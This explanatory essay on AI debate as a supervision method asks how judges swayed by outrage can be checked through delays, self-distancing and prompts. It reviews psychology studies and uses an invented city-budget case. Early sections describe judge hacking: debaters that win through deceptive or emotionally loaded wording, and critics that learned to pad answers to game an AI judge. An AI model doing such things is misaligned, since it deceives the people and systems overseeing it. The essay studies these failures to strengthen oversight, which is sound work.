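# Delay, self-distancing, accuracy prompts and cost-benefit prompts as checks on outrage in judges of AI debate

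## How outrage can decide a debate, and what a better verdict would be

AI debate is a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them. Researchers study it because they expect AI systems to produce answers that no supervisor can check directly, such as a very long program or an estimate based on hundreds of documents. A judge who could not have found the answer alone may still be able to tell which side argues better.

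*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. The debaters take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then reads the transcript and picks the debater who contributed the most true and useful statements. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training makes a debater more likely to repeat whatever it did to win. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes the central assumption as being that telling the truth is easier than lying. If that holds, the reward pushes both debaters toward true statements, since an opponent can expose a lie. The paper leaves open whether people can accurately judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception.

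Much depends on the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes an ideal judge, who starts from accurate prior probabilities, updates them on each piece of evidence the debaters reveal, and gives the verdict that the total supports. Real judges fall short, and a debater may find a "bug" in the human judge much as a player finds one in a game. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge hacking", which it credits to Voudouris and colleagues, for winning a debate by exploiting the judge's errors or biases instead of by being right.

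Judge hacking requires no plan by the debater. If judges favor long answers, training rewards long answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, when they trained a model on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF). With no word limit, the debater in the critic's role wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, and debate then did better than training without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues still think judge hacking is probably the default result unless something restrains the debaters. Human judges are also susceptible. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) slanted one side's presentation with tactics such as jargon and padding, and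 the verdicts of 369 human judges moved 8.6 percentage points toward that side.

None of those tactics was emotional, but Irving and colleagues had already worried about emotion in their 2018 proposal. Suppose a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and the opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading. They wrote that the judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing one.

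### A case to work with

In an invented case, a city has $10 million to spend. Option A buys a drug that will save 2 children. Option B buys road barriers that will save 8 adults. Two AI debaters argue the choice before a judge. The debater for Option A tells the judge that the other side "puts a price on children," and falsely adds that the barrier figures come from the company that makes the barriers, when they come from the public road agency.

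B's debater can answer the claim about the figures by pointing to the agency's report. The remark about putting a price on children is harder to answer, because it contains almost nothing to refute. The city spends the same $10 million either way, so the choice is between some lives and others, but the remark presents it as one between children and money.

That recasting turns the case into what psychologists call a taboo tradeoff, a choice between something people hold sacred, such as a life, and something ordinary, such as money. People often respond to such a choice with moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral violation. Here the outrage is directed at B's side for seeming to make the trade at all.

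A strict rule against lying may not protect the judge, because a judge cannot always tell whether a debater has lied. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* about the original debate proposal, which had judges vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie. In the city's case, one debater may name the manufacturer and the other the road agency, with no document to show which is right. A judge who is already angry at B's side will probably find an accusation that B lied easier to believe.

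The source of the anger also matters. Psychologists call an emotion integral when the case itself causes it, as when a judge bristles at "a price on children", and incidental when the person brings it from elsewhere, such as the previous debate or a quarrel at breakfast. Incidental anger has no bearing on drugs or barriers, so removing it loses nothing. Integral anger is harder to deal with, because it is sometimes a response to a fact that should count.

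### Fast feeling and slow reasoning

Dual-process theory is the usual explanation of how a feeling becomes a verdict. According to *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015), a law review article on the emotions of real judges, people decide either by intuition, which is quick and effortless, or by deliberation, which is slow, follows rules and takes effort. Psychologists often call these System 1 and System 2. Because intuition is so easy, people rely on it more than they should. Psychologists call it the affect heuristic when people settle a question wholly by consulting a feeling. They answer an easy question (how do I feel about this?) in place of a hard one (what do I think about it?). A judge in the city's case who uses the heuristic asks which side is more offensive and votes for the other, without really comparing the drug with the barriers.

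Four checks would be easy to add to a judge's instructions or timetable, and each is meant to give slow, deliberate thinking a larger part in the verdict.

- A forced delay is a period during which the judge cannot yet enter a verdict, which gives the first feeling time to fade.
- Self-distancing has the judge view the situation, and the feelings it provokes, as an outside observer would.
- An accuracy prompt is a short message or question that turns the judge's attention to whether a claim is true.
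- A cost-benefit prompt tells the judge to list and compare the consequences of each option before deciding.

All of these checks are complicated by the fact that slow reasoning does not always correct fast feeling. Wistrich and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman's view that System 2 is more often an apologist for the emotions of System 1 than a critic of them. They also draw on Ziva Kunda's work on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason toward a conclusion one already wants. Kunda argued that people accept such a conclusion only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. That requirement restrains people in many settings, but it is weaker in AI debate, where two skilled debaters have already written a full justification for each possible verdict. An angry judge who gets ten more minutes to think may use them to collect reasons from A's half of the transcript.

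### The outrage shift

To find out whether a check works, a tester first needs to measure how outrage affects judges' choices. Suppose the tester randomly splits a large group of judges in two. Half read the city debate with A's case in plain words, and half read it with A's case in words that provoke outrage. Both versions contain the same factual assertions, including the false one about the manufacturer, and B's statements do not change. The outrage shift is the share of judges who choose A after the provocative wording minus the share who choose A after the plain wording.

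If 40% of judges choose A after the plain wording and 58% after the outraged wording, the outrage shift is 18 percentage points. For Kovařík and Carey's ideal judge it would be zero, because that judge responds to evidence and both transcripts contain the same evidence. We can calculate the shift without knowing the right answer. People may reasonably disagree about 2 children and 8 adults, and the 40% who choose A after the plain wording may have good reasons. The shift measures only the further 18 points that the change of wording produced.

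When the tester adds a check, the figures become 40% and 50%. The check has cut the shift from 18 points to 10. With a different check, 30% choose A after the plain wording and 48% after the outraged wording.

| Condition | Choose A, plain wording | Choose A, outraged wording | Outrage shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 40% | 58% | 18 points |
| Check that weakens the effect of outrage | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
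| Check that lowers support for A across the board | 30% | 48% | 18 points |

The check in the last row lowers support for A by 10 points under both wordings. Outrage therefore still gains A's debater as much support as before, and training would reward it just as strongly. But a tester who looked only at the outraged transcripts would see support for A fall from 58% to 48% with this check and only to 50% with the other, and would wrongly pick this one.

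This could easily happen in practice. A form that asks the judge to count lives favors B whatever words A's debater uses, because 8 is more than 2. The form enforces a view about the city's decision, perhaps a correct one, but it doesn't protect against angry wording, which may help the side with the larger number in the next debate.

### Judges who should have known better

Professional judges train and swear to set their feelings aside, so studying them is a demanding test of whether feelings affect verdicts. Wistrich and colleagues ran six experiments with more than 1,800 judges, mostly trial judges in the United States, at judicial education sessions between 2008 and 2013. Each judge read a randomly assigned version of a hypothetical case. The versions shared the facts that should have settled the legal question but differed in how the judge was likely to feel about a party.

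In one experiment, 508 judges considered a man who had pasted a forged visa into his genuine passport. Most had to say whether this counted as forging an identification card under the relevant law. Half of the judges were told he was a father trying to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant. The others were told that a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen from it. Of those who answered, 44% ruled against the father and 60% against the cartel's man, although the act and the statute were the same. The gap of 16 points is about the size of the hypothetical shift above. Wistrich and colleagues note that most judges would still have ruled the same way on both defendants, even though the two men could hardly have been more different.

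The gaps were larger in other cases. Judges dismissed a marijuana charge 84% of the time when the defendant was a family man dying of bone cancer, and 54% when he was a nineteen-year-old on probation with mild seizures. The only legal question was whether a doctor's statement obtained after the arrest met the statute's requirements. Bankruptcy judges discharged a credit card debt 52% of the time when the debtor had run it up caring for a sick mother, and 32% when the debtor had spent the money on a spring break trip.

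Most of this evidence is about sympathy for one party, which is not the same as outrage at the other. In the experiment closest to outrage, judges decided whether a drug test was lawful after it had led to a search that found drugs in an employee's locker. What the search found has no bearing on that question, but the judges admitted the evidence 44% of the time when the drug was marijuana and 55% when it was heroin, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.08). Three of the four groups had read a harsher version, with $15,000 worth of heroin and a list of contacts at a local high school. In those groups the figures were 42% and 56% (p = 0.04). An early experiment found a difference in the opposite direction, though it was well within chance. A small group of Ohio appellate judges reviewed a ruling against a jail's strip-search policy, and they upheld the ruling somewhat less often when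 the person searched was a nun arrested at an antiwar protest than when it was an armed robber.

A later version of the strip-search case is the most useful for anyone designing a check. Minnesota judges had to decide whether a city could strip-search everyone entering its jail. When the person suing was a student arrested at a tuition protest, 84% ruled against the city, compared with 50% when it was a violent robber. Other judges read that the student or the robber was suing on behalf of a whole class of arrestees, and the figures became 65% and 51%, which cut the gap from 34 points to 14. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that the class action reminded judges of all the people who were not in front of them. The statistical support for this interaction is weak (p = 0.07), but a small change in the procedure seems to have reduced the difference between two cases that the law treats alike,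 as a check on outrage would have to do.

Wistrich and colleagues doubt that the judges knew their feelings were swaying their decisions. They think the judges were more likely arguing to themselves about statutes, precedent and policy at the time. If so, a debate judge's written reasons are weak evidence about what moved the verdict, and a tester would do better to compare verdicts across wordings than to read explanations.

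### Emotional wording and bad arguments

The courtroom experiments changed the facts about a person, whereas a debater who rewords an argument changes only the language. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of rewording on 200 short fallacious arguments, 40 for each of five types of fallacy, such as attacking the person or arguing in a circle. Language models rewrote each argument four times to evoke an emotion, either by adding an anecdote or a vivid image or by swapping in loaded words, which made 1,000 arguments including the originals. Three people read each one, named the fallacy if they saw one, said which emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing the argument was. In an earlier trial of the method, the rewriting left the original fallacy intact 89% of the time.

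After the rewriting, the share of arguments that readers marked as fallacious fell from about 91% to about 86%. Their score for naming the right fallacy fell from 0.563 to about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5%. The score is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed fallacies and wrong labels. Loaded words added the least text and hurt readers' performance the most with three of the four models that Chen and colleagues used. The emotional versions were rated more convincing by an average of only 0.04 of a standard deviation.

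The experiment supports the claim that emotional wording hides bad reasoning, but not the claim that anger is what hides it. Readers who felt anger scored 0.501 and those who felt disgust 0.461, against 0.437 for readers who felt nothing in particular. Readers who felt fear scored 0.283 and those who felt sadness 0.337. Arguments that left readers angry or disgusted were also less convincing than arguments that stirred no particular emotion.

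It is hard to say how much this should reassure anyone. Readers reported their own emotions, so we can't tell whether anger helped them spot fallacies or whether spotting a cheap attack made them angry. The second seems quite possible. The experiment also had no opponent. Anger at an argument counts against that argument, but in a debate, A's debater gains when the judge is angry at B. And all 200 original arguments were fallacious, so a reader who had grown suspicious of everything would have seemed good at spotting fallacies. An experiment on outrage in debate would also need sound arguments and an opponent for the reader to be angry at.

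### When outrage is warranted

Suppose instead that the manufacturer in the city's case really had supplied the barrier figures, and had hidden crash tests in which the barriers failed. A judge who learned this would probably be angry, and for a relevant reason, since the hidden tests put the estimate of 8 lives in doubt, which is a reason to prefer A. A judge who stayed calm and ruled as if nothing had happened would give a worse verdict. Angry wording might even help here, by making a judge notice a fact they would have missed in a flat sentence.

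Philosophers of argument have long held that an appeal to emotion need not be a fallacy. In 1988, Alan Brinton proposed judging an appeal to anger by whether the anger is well grounded and proportionate. Chen and Eger (2026), in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, turned such ideas into a rating scheme. They assembled 1,176 pairs, each with an argument that appeals to emotion and a context that supplies the facts. The material came from British parliamentary debates and Wikipedia-based debate topics, and language models altered some of it, for instance by replacing a United Nations report with an anonymous tweet. For each pair, raters scored how far the context logically supports the argument, whether the type of emotion fits the situation, whether the strength of the appeal matches the severity supported by the context, and whether the appeal is socially acceptable.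 They also scored how justified the appeal was overall.

Raters did not mark an appeal down for emotional strength alone. Chen and Eger compared 893 pairs of arguments that shared a context and differed in emotional intensity, and the stronger appeal received the lower justification score in only 20.7% of them. A check that only dampens strong feeling would therefore suppress many appeals that people consider fair. The support behind an appeal did affect its score. When raters marked an appeal down as out of proportion, the scores were lowest where they said that the context opposed the argument. Among the five more specific reasons they could pick, an unreliable source went with the lowest scores, at 2.69 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 2.92 where they blamed the size of the risk or outcome.

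The false claim in the city's case works on the same concern. If the seller had supplied the figures, anger at B's side for relying on them would have some basis. The road agency supplied them, so it has none. (Chen and Eger studied the sources behind an emotional appeal itself, and an attack on the opponent's source is a slightly different thing.)

Chen and Eger's results suggest that asking whether anger feels justified would not work well as a check for a judge. For appeals to anger, the rating of social acceptability was by far the best predictor of overall justification, with a regression coefficient of 0.602, compared with 0.137 for proportion to the evidence and 0.067 for logical support. Raters agreed only loosely, and the figure for logical support is low partly because logical support varied little in the material. Even so, people seem to approve of anger mainly when it is socially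 acceptable, and few kinds of anger are more acceptable than anger on behalf of children.

The raters also accepted each context without being asked to check whether it was true. Likewise, a judge who believes the story about the manufacturer would sincerely call the outrage at B's side warranted. Whether it is warranted depends on who supplied the figures, which the judge cannot learn by examining the feeling.

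A check therefore has to pass two comparisons. It should shrink the outrage shift when only the wording differs and the outrage has no basis in fact, and it should leave the judges' response unchanged when the facts differ. For example, if proof of a real fraud by the manufacturer raises support for A from 40% to 70% without a check, the same proof should raise support by about as much with one. If it raised support only from 40% to 52%, the check would have made the judges calmer by making them less responsive to fraud.

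## Making the judge wait: how long, and what to think about meanwhile

A forced delay is about the simplest check to add to a debate procedure, and the hope is that anger fades faster than memory of the evidence. Suppose a judge in the city debate is furious at the words "puts a price on children" and much less angry three minutes later, but still remembers who supplied the barrier figures. A delay would then shrink the outrage shift without changing the judge's response to facts.

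Experimenters have given people more time in three ways, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others. Some remove time pressure, comparing people who must answer within seconds with people who can take as long as they like. Finding that a few seconds is too short doesn't help a judge who already reads at leisure. Others impose an empty wait, in which a person who is ready to answer has to sit and do nothing. Others fill the wait with a task, such as an unrelated questionnaire or an instruction about what to consider.

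### Taking away the hurry

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, gave 67 psychology students in Basel ten moral dilemmas. In one, a crew member could throw a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat to keep it afloat. Half the students had 8 seconds to say whether the act was right, and the other half had to wait 3 minutes before answering. In the three dilemmas that involved manhandling an innocent person as a means of saving others, the hurried students said "no" 52% of the time, compared with 31% for those who waited. In the other seven, time made no reliable difference.

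This experiment compared extreme hurry with a long wait, so it can't show which of the two mattered. In a second experiment, Suter and Hertwig told 80 other students either to answer as quickly and intuitively as possible or to take as long as they wished, with no countdown in either case. On the same three dilemmas, 50% of the hurried students' answers were "no", compared with 32% for the unhurried students, who took 12 seconds on average. The unhurried students answered about the same way as those who had been made to wait 3 minutes, so the absence of hurry seems to account for most of the effect.

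Another 34 students spent 3 minutes on a distraction and then answered by intuition. They said "no" 31% of the time, the same rate as the students who had spent the 3 minutes deliberating. This is evidence against the idea that careful reasoning changed the answers.

Even at face value, the result shows only that time made the students more willing to sacrifice one person for several, and philosophers disagree about whether that is an improvement. This effect resembles the form that counts lives, which favors B however A's debater words the case. Suter and Hertwig did not vary the wording of the dilemmas or measure emotion, so they could not have detected a change in the outrage shift. Other researchers have also found it hard to reproduce the effects of time and reflection on such dilemmas.

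### Waiting after an insulting offer

Much of the research on delay and anger uses the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, say €10. The other, the responder, can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Real responders often reject €1 or €2, partly out of anger, giving up money to punish the proposer. The rejection rate is a rough measure of how much anger and a sense of unfairness can lead people to act against their own interest.

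Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, found that responders accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once and 60–80% when they answered after about 10 minutes. Their 2010 working paper reports that the participants were 168 students in Maastricht, half of them in each condition. That leaves about 42 responders per condition, and only some of those received a low offer. Nobody accepted €1 immediately, but 66% accepted it after the delay. For €2 the figures were 16% and 75%. For offers above €2, the delay made no detectable difference.

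Responders in the delay condition saw the offer, then spent the ten minutes filling in a questionnaire before they answered the proposer. A third of them got neutral questions, such as their favorite color, a third got puzzles like those in intelligence tests, and a third gave opinions on social justice. Responders behaved much the same whichever questionnaire they had filled in, but with the low offers split three ways, there were too few responders per questionnaire to tell whether it matters what people think about during a wait. The experiment is good evidence for a ten-minute wait spent on something else, but it didn't test one spent thinking about the offer.

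Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, tested a much longer wait with no set task. In their internet experiment with 1,250 people, proposers could offer an even split or keep 8 units and give the responder 2. Responders decided whether to accept, and then learned that they could revise their decision 24 hours later. In one version each unit was worth €1 in cash. In the other it was worth a lottery ticket with the same expected value and a chance at one of six €500 prizes.

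| Payment | Rejected the 8:2 offer at first | Rejected it after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | 27.68% | 20.54% |
| Cash | 42.55% | 39.36% |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people see the stakes as high, but this conclusion rests on small numbers. With lottery tickets, 11 responders switched from rejecting to accepting and 3 switched the other way. With cash, 9 switched to accepting and 6 to rejecting. The lottery result is significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.029) but would just miss the usual threshold on a two-sided test. The difference between the lottery and cash results is weak evidence that the effect of cooling off depends on perceived stakes.

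Nine of the eleven responders who softened in the lottery version gave a reason like "two lottery tickets are better than none." One admitted rejecting the offer at first to get back at the proposer. When responders recalled how they had felt at their final decision, a day after the offer, those who had received the unfair one still reported more anger than those who had received an even split. Reported anger did not differ significantly between the lottery and cash versions. So the people who changed their minds may have been no calmer than the others, but may have been thinking about what they stood to win. A debate judge has no such prize to think about, and it isn't obvious what would take its place unless the procedure supplies something.

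Very short waits may even make people harsher. In *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014) showed 204 students a series of 64 offers and blocked any response for 1, 2, 8 or 15 seconds, with nothing to do in between. The longer the students waited, the less often they accepted a mildly unfair 60:40 split. They tended to reject 90:10 splits however long they waited. Some students who would otherwise have accepted a mildly unfair offer seem to have talked themselves out of it during the wait. The statistical support is modest, since it rests on a one-sided test (p = 0.03), and 15 seconds is a short cooling-off period.

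Ferguson and colleagues also reviewed eight earlier studies of how time affects ultimatum responders. Some researchers had found more acceptance after a delay, and others had found no effect. In some experiments, the researchers told people in the delay condition to reconsider, which makes them more likely to change their answer whether or not they have cooled down. That objection also applies to the second-chance email that Oechssler and colleagues sent, although their cash group received the same email and its answers barely changed.

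### An empty pause can keep anger alive

A debate judge is an outsider to the dispute, unlike an ultimatum responder, who is angry about their own treatment. In *Costly Third-Party Interventions*, Gummerum, Van Dillen and colleagues (2016) studied outsiders by asking 149 adults in southern England to spend at least 3 minutes writing about either an event that had made them furious or last night's dinner. The participants then spent 3 minutes looking at a blank screen or playing Tetris. After that, they considered every way one stranger could divide 10 points with another, and could spend their own points to punish the divider, who lost two points for each one spent.

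Angry participants punished unfair divisions more than calm ones did after waiting at a blank screen, but not after playing Tetris. The angry memory also left people reporting significantly more anger than the dinner did, but only if they had waited. When Gummerum and colleagues repeated the experiment with 148 adults who could compensate the victim instead of punishing the divider, angry participants gave less than calm ones, again only after the blank screen. They suggest that a feeling needs attention to last, and that a game takes up the attention people would otherwise keep giving to their anger.

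No group in the experiment decided immediately after the writing task, so designers can't tell whether the blank screen made the anger worse, left it unchanged or reduced it slightly. The result does show that three idle minutes don't reliably clear anger. The experiment also concerns only incidental anger, like that of a judge still angry about the previous debate.

Wang, Sivanathan and colleagues (2011), in *Retribution and emotional regulation*, compared a delay with no delay in a series of five experiments on punishment by victims and third parties. Delay lowered punishment in the first experiment, but the average hides differences in how people think while they wait. After a delay, people who ruminated on their feelings punished more than those who reinterpreted the situation or were distracted. A judge who has just read an accusation, can't yet vote and has no other instructions would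 probably ruminate, which means going over a grievance again and again. The line about a price on children is short and memorable, unlike the road agency's figures, so the judge could easily keep repeating it.

### Does waiting make a good argument count for more?

Lower punishment is at best half of what a debate judge needs. A delay would be far more valuable if it made judges better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, particularly when the subject disgusts them. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, seemed to have found this effect. Their participants read a story about incest between consenting adult siblings, which people tend to condemn from feeling and keep condemning whatever anyone argues. They also read either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings, then either answered straight away or had extra time to reflect.

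The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only among those who had the extra time. A check on outrage has to leave judges responsive to good reasons, and the delay appeared to make people whose first reaction was revulsion more responsive to them.

The original result did not hold up in two later replications. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which takes its title from the original paper, reports both, and they were preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plans in advance. Czech students read the sibling story and a strong or weak argument, then had either no time or 2 minutes to think about it. In the first replication, with 347 students, neither argument strength, thinking time nor their combination influenced judgments. In the second, with 717, argument strength had a very small effect, which the 2 minutes did not change. Both samples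 were considerably larger than the original study's.

One can still defend the idea behind the original experiment. The students barely distinguished the strong argument from the weak one in either condition, and a delay can't magnify a difference that readers hardly notice. The two minutes might matter with better arguments or a different population, and the replicators allow that the effect may depend on context or sample. But a designer who cites the original in favor of a delay would also have to cite the two larger experiments against it. And a debate judge reading an unfamiliar technical argument may find it just as hard as the Czech students did to notice which side argues well.

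The original article's other experiment has fared no better. Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave some participants the Cognitive Reflection Test before a set of moral dilemmas. The test has three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Resisting the tempting answers was supposed to make people more reflective, and those who took the test first did give more answers that favored the greater good. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the result, by Cova and colleagues in 2018 and Boyce and colleagues in 2023. The experiment involved no waiting, but it tested the broader idea that a brief push toward reflection changes moral judgment, and the evidence for that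 idea is now weaker than it was in 2012.

### Punishing more, and punishing the right people

Researchers at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf published three experiments in 2024 that separate the effects of hurry, waiting and what people think about while they wait unusually well. They also distinguished punishing people for what they did from punishing them regardless of what they did, a distinction that a debate procedure needs too.

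Their participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 10 cents, and if both defect, neither gains anything. If only one defects, the defector gains 20 cents and the cooperator loses 10. Each participant played 20 rounds, each with a different partner. The partners were in fact programs, half of which cooperated and half of which defected. After each round, the participant could pay a few cents to take ten times as much from the partner.

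Suppose a participant cooperated, the partner defected and the participant then paid to punish. The punishment may be a response to the defection, or the participant may just be someone who punishes a lot. The researchers estimated this general tendency, *b*, from rounds in which both players had cooperated and there was nothing to punish. If *M* is the probability that a cooperator punishes a defection because it was a defection, then a cooperator punishes a defector with an overall probability of

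*M* + (1 − *M*) × *b*.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters. If *M* is 0.60 and *b* is 0.10, cooperators punish 64% of defectors. If hurry lowers *M* to 0.55 and raises *b* to 0.20, they still punish 64%. Someone who counted only those punishments would conclude that hurry had no effect, even though it had made people twice as likely to punish a partner who had done nothing wrong.

In the first experiment, 206 people played either with a 5-second limit on each decision or with no limit and a suggestion to deliberate carefully. The time limit lowered *M* and raised *b*. It also led people who had themselves defected to punish cooperative partners more often. The actual difference in time was small, with the median decision about punishment taking 2.4 seconds with the limit and 3.5 seconds without it. The effects were also small, with a Cohen's *w* of 0.05 to 0.09, where 0.1 already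 counts as small.

Two other studies have tested whether hurry affects punishment, with mixed results. In *Time Pressure Weakens Social Norm Maintenance in Third-Party Punishment*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) had 31 participants judge how one stranger divided money with another. Participants left 21% of the very unfair divisions unpunished with a one-second countdown and 12% with no time limit. *Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games* found punishment rates of 6.3% under time pressure and 6.5% without it, and no substantial difference in any of the mechanisms of punishment it distinguished. The evidence against hurrying a judge is therefore decent but not overwhelming, though it is still easy to act on because hardly anyone would argue that a countdown improves verdicts.

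In the second Düsseldorf experiment, about half of the 508 participants could punish immediately. The others had to wait 30 seconds each time and were told to deliberate carefully. Those who waited punished defectors more, and *b* did not change. They also punished fellow defectors more when they had defected themselves, which the researchers call hypocritical punishment. Because the same participants received both the wait and the instruction, we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered.

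In the third experiment, all 527 participants waited 30 seconds before each decision about punishment. One group had to consider whether punishing would be profitable and how it would affect their own balance. The other had to consider how fair the partner's behavior had been and whether the partner deserved punishment. The fairness group punished defectors more, while the profit group more often punished cooperative partners after defecting themselves. The profit group also had a higher *b*, though that difference disappears if the analysis leaves out the first four rounds, which began as practice.

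Both groups waited equally long, so the length of the wait cannot explain the difference between them. Other studies also suggest that length isn't the main factor, because longer waits don't consistently go with milder decisions. Ten minutes with a questionnaire made ultimatum responders far more forgiving, half a minute of deliberation made cooperators more punitive, and three minutes at a blank screen didn't calm angry people. The evidence that content matters more than length is still indirect. The Düsseldorf experiment didn't vary length and content together, and the effect of its instructions on *M* was tiny (*w* = 0.03). It also had no third group left to its own thoughts, so it's unclear whether thinking about fairness raised punishment or thinking about profit lowered it.

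The fairness instruction is riskier in debate than in the game. The game's participant knew for certain that the partner had defected, so thinking about what the partner deserved meant thinking about an established fact. A debate judge doesn't know whether B's side relied on the manufacturer's figures, and has to decide that as part of the judgment. If the judge already believes A's false accusation, spending two minutes on what B's side deserves would probably harden the verdict against B, and the judge would feel conscientious about it.

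Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, add to the suspicion that a wait mostly lets whatever is already on someone's mind affect their judgment. They analyzed the judgments of 157 students on stories in which the outcome didn't match the intention. In one, a woman stirs what she believes is sugar into a friend's coffee, but it is poison. Before judging the stories, some students read a short text on when it does and doesn't make sense to explain things by their purpose, and the others read an unrelated passage. All the students then either had 2 seconds to answer or had to wait 10 seconds first.

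Among participants who had to wait, those who read the text about purpose were less likely to judge by outcome instead of intention. The text made no detectable difference among those who had to hurry. Davenport and Coley had expected the text to push judgments the other way, and they describe their evidence as limited. They also tested the two timing conditions separately, so they did not establish that waiting changed the text's effect. If the pattern is real, it is worth considering what a judge reads last before the wait. In a debate, that is likely to be a closing statement by a debater who will have learned what to say there to sway the judge.

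A general instruction to reflect won't necessarily help either. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. A judge in the city debate who spends the wait thinking about reasons might therefore hold more firmly to the norm "never put a price on a child" without reconsidering the 8 adults.

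### Talking instead of waiting

Perhaps the trouble is that the judge waits alone, and a second judge could help by asking where the claim about the manufacturer came from, or by calling the line about children a cheap shot. Research on juries, the obvious precedent, is discouraging. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied punitive damages, which a jury orders a defendant to pay as punishment on top of any compensation. Discussion led jurors to higher awards than they had favored individually, which Sunstein and colleagues call a severity shift. They attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. Discussion also made individual awards more erratic, instead of evening out jurors' quirks.

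Dollar awards have no upper limit and a debate verdict has only two options, so the severity shift may not carry over directly. But the jurors also rated how severe the punishment should be on a fixed scale, and there discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. That pattern is worse for debate because it could increase the outrage shift. Suppose the plain wording leaves one group of judges mildly annoyed with B's side and the provocative wording leaves another group angry. Discussion could then make the first group milder and the second harsher. Discussion may still help judges catch a false claim, since one of them may have read the road agency's report. But it is a poor way to calm them, which is a reason to collect separate votes before anyone talks.

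### What to put in the timetable

The most defensible rule is to set no countdown and let judges read the transcript and reach a verdict at their own pace. Paying them a flat fee per verdict would undermine this, because it rewards them for hurrying.

There is a weaker case for a short wait with a set task. In the city debate, the verdict button could stay inactive for two minutes while the judge finds the passages that bear on who supplied the barrier figures and notes whether either side produced a document. The task should concern what is in dispute, not what anyone deserves. The judge could instead list each option's costs and benefits. Any task should come after the last statement, so that the judge doesn't spend the wait thinking about a debater's parting line.

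No experiment has identified the best length for the delay. Half a minute was enough for an instruction to have some effect in Düsseldorf, while a full day had little effect on responders playing for cash. Waiting two minutes on each of 200 verdicts would take 6 hours and 40 minutes of judges' time, so it makes sense to allow little more time than the task needs.

When judges are still angry from an earlier debate, the Tetris result suggests instead giving them a few minutes of an absorbing, unrelated activity between transcripts. The next debate hasn't begun, so they have no evidence to forget.

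A pause with no assigned task shouldn't count as a safeguard, because its effect depends on what judges happen to think about, and an angry judge is likely to think about whatever caused the anger. Such a pause will help some judges and probably do others no harm. None of these experiments tested whether a wait narrows the gap between people's responses to the same facts in calm and provocative wording. A study that tests this with debate judges should include a group that completes the task with no enforced wait, because the task alone may produce the whole benefit, which would make the wait unnecessary.

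## Asking the judge to take an outsider's view of their own reaction

A judge with nothing to do during a wait will probably keep going over the line about putting a price on children. In self-distancing, the judge instead looks at their own anger as an outside observer would. Psychologists contrast this with self-immersion, in which people relive an event through their own eyes. Self-distancing also differs from distractions such as a game of Tetris, because the judge still attends to the anger, only from another viewpoint, and so doesn't have to put the case aside.

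### How to step back

Experimenters have used a mental picture, a change of name and a piece of writing, sometimes in combination.

Mischkowski, Kross and Bushman (2012), in *Flies on the wall are less aggressive*, used the mental picture with students whom someone had just berated. The students recalled the scene. According to Ohio State University's *"Self-Distancing" Can Help People Calm Aggressive Reactions, Study Finds* (2012), the instructions then told them to "move away from the situation to a point where you can now watch" it from a distance, to watch it as though it were happening again to "the distant you", and to analyze their feelings from there. They replayed the scene for 45 seconds.

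In distanced self-talk, people think about themselves by name instead of as "I". *Distanced self-talk increases rational self-interest* (Gainsburg, Sowden and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that is easy to copy. Participants typed in their first name at the start. Before a decision, the instructions explained that some people think about themselves in the third person and asked participants to do the same. Maria, for example, would ask herself "What should Maria do?", while people in the comparison group asked "What should I do?" The answer options were worded to match, so Maria saw "Maria keeps $10" instead of "I keep $10".

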